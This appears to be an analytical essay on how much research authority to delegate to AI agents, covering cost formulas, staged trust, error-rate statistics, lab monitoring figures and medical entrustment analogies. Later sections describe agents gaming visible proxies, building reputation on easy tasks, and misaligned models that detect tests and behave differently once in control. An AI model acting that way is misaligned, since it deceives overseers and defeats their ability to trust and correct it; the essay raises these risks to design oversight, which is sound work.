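A wrong choice doesn't always cost the full V. Let d be the chance that someone notices the mistake in time, and r the share of V that the group can recover by changing course. If both are the same whoever made the choice, delegating pays when

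C > (q − a)(1 − dr)V.

| Situation | V | d | r | Expert's time must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody catches mistakes | 100 | 0 | 0.8 | 17 |
| Much smaller stakes | 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Much larger stakes | 10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1,700 |
| Someone catches half of the mistakes | 100 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10.2 |
| Someone catches nine in ten | 100 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Someone catches nine in ten, but too late | 100 | 0.9 | 0 | 17 |

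The last row shows that noticing a mistake doesn't help if nobody can undo it. Dropping a good project is easy to undo, but the mistake is hard to notice because the project never produces results. A bad project that goes ahead produces disappointing results that people can see. A laboratory might therefore reasonably let a model start cheap experiments before letting it cancel anything.

V has to include any damage a wrong choice does beyond the lost opportunity, such as exposing patients' data. If the worse project would also cause harm worth 1,000, V rises from 100 to 1,100 and the limit rises from 17 to 187.

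The time saved by delegating can also be spent on a check that the laboratory would not otherwise run. Without a check, the average loss from mistakes is 23 for the expert and 40 for the model. A check that catches half of the model's mistakes, when 80% of the value is recoverable, reduces the 40 to 24. Delegating with the check is then worthwhile if the expert's time costs more than the check plus 1. Anthropic estimates that automatic code review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they reached users. A poor choice of project is probably harder to detect than a bug, since it doesn't make anything crash.

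Under this rule, token approval does worse than letting the model decide alone. If the expert spends time worth 5 glancing at each choice and always approves, the result is 60 − 5 = 55, compared with 60 without the expert. Properly examining a random fifth of the choices brings a fifth of the benefit and takes a fifth of the time, so it is worthwhile only if examining all of them would be, unless the laboratory also uses the sample to learn how good the model is.

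An expert's time is better spent on decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this approach. It acknowledges that people cannot approve every action an agent takes, and recommends that they make the decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

### What laboratories hand over

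By its own measurements, OpenAI had built an "automated research intern" by September 2026. By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On OpenAI's account, the intern makes choices within set limits, while people still decide the research priorities, which ideas and results to pursue, and whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems.

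People often step in even within those limits. Over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Agents therefore completed less than half of the successful tasks unaided, and an even smaller share of all tasks of that length, since some failed. If agents succeeded on 80% of the tasks, for example, they completed fewer than 40% without help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and excluded those with an uncertain outcome, so the figures may be least informative about the work that is hardest to judge.

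Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce is high-level planning. That is weak evidence about who does the planning, because telling a team to drop a project takes only a few words.

According to Anthropic figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where the system does most of the work but a person still supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research at level 5, where Claude would identify the problem, decide what work it required, test a solution and deploy it without human involvement. The 26% therefore measures how much of the work Claude does, and is little evidence of who chose that work.

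Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages. It acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

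About 30,000 agents work at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, too many for people to watch each one. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens. Mint reports that a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automatic review, and that about 50 cases reach a person. Business Today gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, so people see about one transcript in every one or two million through this channel. The monitors look for threats, so the researchers who use the agents probably have to catch poor research decisions themselves. But they are busy too, and Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

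Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in a larger dataset of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the field.

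*When AI builds itself* also reports a test of whether Claude could make some of the researchers' decisions better than they did. Anthropic used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments just before a researcher took a detour. Claude models saw the session up to that point and proposed the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step in 51% of comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

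Anthropic warns that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because it deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the first kind of moment and 20% of the second, and every moment were one kind or the other, it would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers could have done better at more than 68% of them (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50). Letting the model overrule researchers by default would therefore make sense only if they were wrong most of the time.

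Hindsight probably exaggerates both results. The judge had information about where the researcher's step led, but nobody had tried the model's step, which makes it look better when the researcher's step was a detour and worse when it succeeded. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone because all the models faced the same moments. There were only 129 of these moments, so each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points. The decisions were also small, and a researcher could usually reverse them within the session. Anthropic itself reports that Claude's judgment about which goals to choose still has large gaps.

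The companies took all of these measurements themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an outside assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. According to Kanke, this assessment found no evidence of agents setting research agendas or budgets. The report's executive summary doesn't mention this finding and focuses on whether agents could start operating without human knowledge or permission.

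METR depended on the companies' cooperation. The companies could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their non-public information, and they could have details about themselves removed. An absence of evidence also doesn't rule out less visible influence. If researchers regularly adopt directions that an agent suggested, the agent has some real authority over the agenda, even if the company truthfully says that people set it. The finding is also quickly becoming outdated, since the share of work Claude "leads" at Anthropic rose from under 1% in February to 26% by August.

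### Values and responsibility

If a model came to choose projects better than any expert, the decision rule would favour delegating even when the expert's time was free. Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, argues that people should still make these choices. He describes science as dividing limited time, attention and money among endless possibilities. He argues that a problem's importance depends on personal goals, ethics and collective priorities, so choosing one expresses values. Someone also has to answer for the choice, and Tan holds that an AI system cannot.

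The decision rule partly supports him, because no one can use it until someone has said what the better project is worth, and to whom. A cancer charity and a chip manufacturer would value the same two projects differently, and even a model that predicted results perfectly couldn't determine which values they should have.

One reply is that funders already delegate such choices. A government gives money to an agency, which relies on panels of unelected scientists. Some funders, including the British Academy, draw lots among proposals that reviewers consider good enough. A funder can answer for its decision to use a lottery, even though the lottery itself has no values and can't be held responsible. By the same reasoning, a funder could state its priorities, let a model choose among the proposals, and take responsibility for the outcome.

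The reply refutes the claim that nobody can delegate these choices to a machine, but it doesn't show that a model can replace a panel. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that managers can check a human subordinate's understanding in conversation, and that people absorb many of the deeper reasons for their work through socialisation. An AI agent needs those reasons stated explicitly, in a form it can follow and the principal can inspect later.

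Few funders could write down all their reasons for a funding decision. An instruction to support important, feasible and original research doesn't specify how much importance to give up for more originality. Experts in the TASTE study disagreed about such trade-offs, and the models gave novelty almost no weight. A model that follows the instruction has to settle the trade-off with a value judgment the funder never stated. A lottery avoids this problem because it favours no kind of proposal, whereas a model may favour the same kind every time, at every funder that uses it.

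Tan also objects that research is supposed to give people understanding, and compares automating it to taking a forklift to the gym. That is a good reason for people to keep choosing and evaluating projects meant mainly to help them understand something. The objection matters less to a company that wants a cheaper battery and doesn't mind who understands the chemistry, as long as the battery is safe.

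A funder can sign off on thousands of choices made by a model, but if its staff have no time to examine any of them, its authority is only formal. It can answer for choosing the model, as it could for choosing a lottery, but it can't explain why one applicant got the money and another didn't. To explain that to applicants, it would have to limit the model to as many choices as its staff can properly examine.

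## Matching authority to evidence from the same domain

Staff who can properly examine only some of a model's choices have to decide when to accept the rest without a full review. The most direct evidence is how well the model has made the same kind of choice before. For example, an agent might help a machine learning group with ablations. In these experiments, researchers remove one part of a system, such as a training step, and measure how much worse the system gets. The researchers now approve every ablation, but they would like to let the agent choose ablations and later, perhaps, research directions.

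### The unit of evidence

The group needs evidence about this version of the system, this kind of decision and this field. A change in any of these can make an old record misleading.

The system includes the scaffold (the software around the model) as well as the model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, observes that a new model is easier to name than a change to the scaffold, so people often credit the model with gains that come from the whole system. It recommends varying the model, the memory, the checking software and the number of retries separately where possible. The shadow evaluations of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used different scaffolds, so they don't show whether the model or the scaffold caused the differences in results.

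A system can be good at one kind of research decision and poor at another. Models in Kanke's rTaste study proposed worthwhile experiments but ranked them badly, so a record of good proposals would not have justified letting them choose among experiments. Performance can also vary by field. The models that Gong and colleagues trained to judge management research did much worse in other social sciences.

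A narrow definition makes a record more relevant, but the record then takes longer to build. Medical schools face the same problem with entrustable professional activities, which are pieces of work that a trainee gradually takes over from a supervisor. *Proposed definition of competencies for surgical neuro-oncology training* defines these activities as observable and measurable units of professional practice, whereas competencies describe a person's knowledge, skills and attitudes. *Developing entrustable professional activities for family medicine training in South Africa* reports that trainers first wrote activities for single clinical skills, but moved to broader ones, such as managing a clinic or a hospital's list of operations. A four-year programme then needs only 30 to 40 activities, few enough for several assessors to observe each one over time. Each description also has to make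 the clinical setting clear.

For the agent, a workable unit might be choosing the next ablation on a small language model, at a cost of up to $20. Deciding whether to remove one particular layer is too narrow a unit because it comes up too rarely. "Research decisions" is so broad that the agent could build a good record entirely on easy ones.

### From past decisions to wider authority

The group can extend the agent's authority in steps, collecting evidence at each one:

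| Step | What the agent does | What the group can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | It chooses among ablations that the group has already run | Whether it picks the informative ones | How it does on new problems |
| Parallel decisions | It records a choice before the researchers make theirs, and nobody acts on it | How it does on live problems, and where it differs from people | How a project goes when its choices shape the work |
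| Advice | It shows the researchers its choice before they decide | Whether people choose better with its help | How it does when nobody corrects it |
| Bounded choice | It runs ablations within a budget, and people audit a random sample | How often its own choices go wrong | How it does when more is at stake |
| Wider authority | It gets a larger budget or a related kind of decision, with fewer audits | How it does over long periods | Rare failures, and ones that take years to appear |

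Testing a model on past decisions takes little effort and works unusually well for ablations. A group that has run every ablation in a set knows which was the most informative, but for most other decisions, records show results only for the option people chose. The results may have been in the model's training data, so the group should use unpublished work.

If the agent and the researchers decide separately what to run, before anyone knows the results, the answers can't have leaked. Only their disagreements help show who chooses better. If they pick the same ablation in 160 of 200 cases, the group can run both choices in the other 40 and have someone judge the results without knowing who picked what. This is practical for ablations, but not for year-long projects.

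Once researchers see the agent's advice, their choices no longer provide an independent comparison. The group can hide the advice for a random half of the decisions and compare the results. It also needs to know whether the researchers still notice bad advice. For the most consequential decisions at AI companies, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose slipping in deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many of them people override. The US Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray screens. For a research group, the flawed proposal might be an ablation that removes two components at once, so that nobody could tell which one mattered.

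For bounded choice, *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a "delegation envelope". The agent acts alone inside the limits, asks a person at the boundary, and either escalates or does nothing outside it. When it isn't sure whether an action *a* falls within the rules, it may go ahead only if

Pr(*a* is within the rules) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. The agent might have to be 80% sure for a $5 ablation and 99% sure for one that would use up a shared allowance of computing time. If the agent supplies these probabilities itself, the rule works only if its calibration is good. An agent that claims to be 99% sure and is right 80% of the time gets little restraint from the higher threshold.

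When the group widens the agent's authority, it should raise one limit at a time, so it can tell what caused any decline. For a new kind of decision, it should go back to tests on past decisions.

### How many decisions it takes

A test of ordinary size gives a less precise estimate than people tend to expect. The standard error of a success rate p over n independent decisions is √(p(1 − p)/n). The best result on TASTE was 60% on 92 pairs, which gives a standard error of 0.051. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 10 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Halving the margin would take four times as many pairs, or 368.

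Average success matters less when a rare mistake can do great damage. With ablations, the worst mistake is probably to leave out the one that would have exposed a false claim. Suppose that the agent makes serious errors at a rate e, and that the group finds none in n independent decisions. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on e is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

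(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n.

After 30 decisions without a serious error, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 decisions with no serious errors, or about 475 with one.

Those 300 decisions have to be independent. If they come from 30 projects, and the agent tends to get either all the choices in a project right or all of them wrong, they count as only 30. The group also has to notice the errors. If reviewers catch half of them, 300 decisions with no errors found show only that the error rate is below about 2%. Planting errors gives a rough estimate of how many the reviewers catch, but it is probably too high because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, people behave differently when they suspect a test.

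How low the rate has to be depends on what an error costs. If a serious error costs L and a researcher's time costs C per decision, delegating breaks even at an error rate of C/L. Showing that the agent's rate is lower takes about 3L/C flawless decisions. Here is what that means if C is $50:

| Possible serious error | Cost | Break-even error rate | Flawless decisions required |
|---|---|---|---|
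| A few wasted runs | $500 | 10% | 30 |
| Weeks of work on a false lead | $5,000 | 1% | 300 |
| A failed large training run | $1 million | 0.005% | 60,000 |

The calculation assumes that the researcher never makes serious errors, so it is stricter than necessary. Even so, no realistic record could by itself justify leaving the last kind of decision to the agent.

General scores can still contribute as a prior, an estimate from before the new evidence. Suppose that models with similar general scores have made the better choice in about 60% of their disagreements with researchers. The group can express this as Beta(6,4), a probability distribution that gives the expectation the same weight as ten earlier decisions, six right and four wrong. Now suppose that the agent is right in 22 of the 40 disagreements from the parallel step. Adding the new results gives Beta(28,22), with a mean of

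(6 + 22) / (10 + 40) = 0.56.

Based on the prior alone, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.30 and 0.86. Adding the 40 decisions narrows the range to roughly 0.42 to 0.69, with about an 80% chance that the agent usually chooses better than the researchers when they disagree. That may be enough to let the agent make decisions about ablations that take little compute.

The general score raised the estimate only from 0.55 to 0.56. If the group had given it the weight of 100 decisions, the mean would have been 0.59. To justify that much weight, the group would need evidence that general scores had accurately predicted how earlier models chose ablations. Such evidence is especially hard to find among the leading models because their general scores are close together.

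### Withdrawing authority

The group should decide in advance when it would withdraw the agent's authority. Suppose it accepts minor mistakes in 5% of choices, audits choices in batches of 50, and withdraws authority if a batch contains six or more mistakes. A batch has about a 4% chance of triggering a withdrawal if the true rate is still 5%, and a 78% chance if the rate has risen to 15%. But a group that audits one choice in five needs 250 choices to fill a batch, so a decline could continue for months before anyone acted on it.

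A single serious error should suspend an agent's authority, as should any attempt to exceed its limits or any change to its model, scaffold or tools. A false report should too, even if it does no immediate harm, because much of the other evidence about the agent comes from its reports.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose automating some of this. In their framework, a sudden drop in an agent's reputation or a warning from a monitor immediately cancels the agent's permissions and those of any agents it has passed work to. After a failure, another agent can take over automatically if the work is reversible, but the system has to stop or call in a person if the work is critical and irreversible.

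### What existing schemes require

Tomašev and colleagues also describe how an agent could gain authority. They distinguish its reputation, which is a public record, from the trust someone places in it for a particular task. An agent with an excellent reputation may still not be trusted enough for a high-stakes task. They suggest that an agent hold a portfolio of credentials for specific skills and face fewer restrictions as trust in it grows.

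Tomašev and colleagues also recommend delegating only work that someone can verify precisely, and splitting everything else into smaller parts until that is possible. The ablation agent's work divides up well. Choosing research directions is harder to divide this way, because a year's programme can consist entirely of verifiable experiments and still be pointless. They give open-ended research as an example of work that requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight.

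Other schemes sort agents by how much they do alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such schemes to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every step.

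Feng and colleagues propose certificates that set the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may work in a particular environment. Developers would have to renew a certificate whenever the agent or the environment changed. This is close to the unit of evidence that the ablation group needs, but the certificate guarantees only that the agent won't act more independently than its level allows, not that it will make good decisions. To measure how much supervision an agent needs, they would start it on a task without help and add help until its score passed a threshold. Using this method for research judgment would first require a reliable way to score that judgment.

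*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) grades autonomy on six levels, from 0 to 5, and reports it separately from capability, reliability and risk. A Level 3 system chooses experiments within a question that people have set, while a Level 4 system forms its own subsidiary questions within a broad field. King points out that a Level 3 system may make an important discovery and a Level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work.

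Researchers also find such levels hard to assign. When a second coder reclassified ten systems for *Autonomous Research Agents*, the two coders agreed on the level of autonomy for only half of them, though the second coder worked only from abstracts. The survey placed nine systems at the level where results feed back into the next step. Only one of these, a materials science platform from before the era of language models, used an outside measurement to decide what to try next. A high level therefore shows that people are less involved in the research, but it is weak evidence that reducing their involvement was justified.

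The right level of autonomy also depends on the setting. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) accepts full autonomy as a goal for laboratories that own their equipment but rejects it for shared national facilities, where failures are costly and users' experiments vary widely.

AI companies' thresholds for research capability determine when a company should strengthen its safeguards, and crossing one doesn't give a model authority to decide anything. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for more security if a model could fully automate the role of an entry-level researcher at the company, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now promises Risk Reports every three to six months, as Zvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It also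 promises review by outside experts, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

The current threshold refers to "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic expects it may soon meet that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company already has. METR's outside assessment in November found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Much of the acceleration could come from faster execution, so a company could cross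 the threshold with models whose research judgment was still poor.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose more specific evidence. They separate direction-setting (choosing questions and experiments) from authorization (approving steps that would be harmful or hard to reverse if wrong). Companies would report how much computing power agents can use at their own discretion and which decisions only people may authorize. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones.

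Medicine comes closest to matching authority to evidence from the same domain, because supervisors give trainees more independence one task at a time. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* gives a supervision scale for radiation technologists in Taiwan. A trainee first watches, then works alongside a supervisor, then works alone with the supervisor standing by. Later the supervisor checks every item, then only the key items, then key items only when necessary. Eventually the trainee works independently and can teach others. According to *Entrustment of student supervision to GP trainees*, such levels reduce the risk of trusting a trainee too early.

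Supervisors have less guidance than this orderly scale suggests. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* reports no known gold standard for deciding when to entrust a task, and few clear boundaries between levels. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* notes that ratings can reflect a supervisor's bias. Supervisors also often decide implicitly, guided by what the clinic needs that day, according to *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*. A research group short of reviewers would face the same pressure. Unlike a hospital assessing trainees, though, it can test an agent on hundreds of past decisions in a day.

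### Objections to going domain by domain

A model may be replaced before it has built up a record. If the group makes 20 ablation choices a week, it needs 15 weeks to reach 300, and by then the developer may have released a successor. The group can quickly repeat the tests on past decisions with the new version, and it can let the old version keep its authority while the new one makes decisions in parallel. Ten similar groups that pooled their records would reach 300 in a week and a half.

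The old version's record could also count at a discount. If each earlier decision counts as a fifth of a new one, 300 flawless decisions by the old version are worth 60, and the new version has to make 240 more to reach 300. The right discount is a guess, but it should be steep because a new version can do worse than the old one. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 met fewer of the integrity requirements than Opus 4.8, the version before it.

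Domains and kinds of decision also lack sharp borders. Ablations on a language model, for example, resemble ablations on an image model. Medical supervisors deal with this case by case. A supervisor may trust a student to question a 29-year-old with a cough, but has to reconsider if the patient is 49 and also has chest pain. King wants AI systems to recognise when a problem is outside the domain in which they were validated, and to request help. An agent that is bad at this would leave that domain without noticing, so the group should set limits that software can enforce, such as a maximum cost or a list of permitted datasets.

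Late results are a more serious problem. A group that chooses four research directions a year would need 75 years to make 300 such decisions, and each might take years to judge. No single group will ever have a statistical record for these choices. Universities appoint professors on similarly little evidence, but they can also draw on long experience with people.

The group may be tempted to use early signs of success instead, but the agent may then learn to produce those signs. Hullman (2026) argues in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that whenever people reward a visible proxy for quality, they should expect effort to shift towards it. An agent rewarded for informative ablations might favour those with large, striking effects over dull checks that occasionally save a paper from a serious error. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could also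 improve its reputation by taking only easy tasks. Assigning tasks and audits at random makes this harder.

Hullman doesn't believe any automated reviewer can be immune to gaming. She recommends stating what a signal shows about a specific decision, and under what assumptions. For instance, an agent's clean record on ablations would support letting it choose more ablations of the same size, but not letting it decide which papers to publish.

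A misaligned model would be harder to guard against. Pistillo and colleagues cite evidence that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A misaligned model that does this could make thousands of good choices while little is at stake, then behave differently once it controls something important. The 3/n bound doesn't cover this case because it assumes that later decisions resemble earlier ones.

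Finally, waiting for proof slows research. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If an agent is as good as the researchers, every month of parallel decisions wastes the researchers' time. This is a strong objection to requiring the same evidence for every decision, since a group that can undo a bad choice for a few dollars needn't wait for even 30 good decisions before delegating. The objection is weak when a million-dollar training run is at stake.

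### When the agent asks for more

Suppose that after a year, reviewers have audited 320 of the agent's ablation choices across many projects and found no serious errors. The agent then proposes to choose the group's research directions as well.

The agent's record supports letting it continue with ablations, perhaps on a larger budget, but is much weaker evidence about its judgment of research directions. People had already set the question behind each ablation, the result arrived within hours, and the group had the budget to run the alternatives. None of this is true of a research direction. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) describes the gap between performance on closed-ended questions and on open-ended research as the main constraint on autonomous science, and the agent's record consists almost entirely of closed-ended work. On King's scale, granting the request would move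 the agent from Level 3 to at least Level 4.

Part of the agent's record is still relevant, because it has reported its results accurately and kept within its limits, which the group would want from any system with more authority. So the group could reasonably start taking its advice on research directions, as long as the researchers write down their own choices first.

Tests on past decisions would help less here than they did with ablations, because the group knows only how the directions it pursued turned out. It could learn more by creating a smaller kind of decision with faster results. For example, it could set aside 5% of its computing budget for two-week pilot studies that the agent chooses, alongside the same number that the researchers choose, and have outsiders judge all of them blind. A year would give 26 of each. If about half of the pilots succeeded, the margin of error on the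 difference between the two success rates would be about 27 percentage points. The group could then tell if the agent chose much worse than the researchers, but it couldn't detect a small difference in either direction.

People would still make the final decision on whether the pilots' results were sound. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) describes a level with the same arrangement, where AI carries out much of the research but humans verify and accept it. People would also choose the year's main direction and authorise any large training run. The agent could record its own choice of direction in a sealed file, which the group would open when the results came in.
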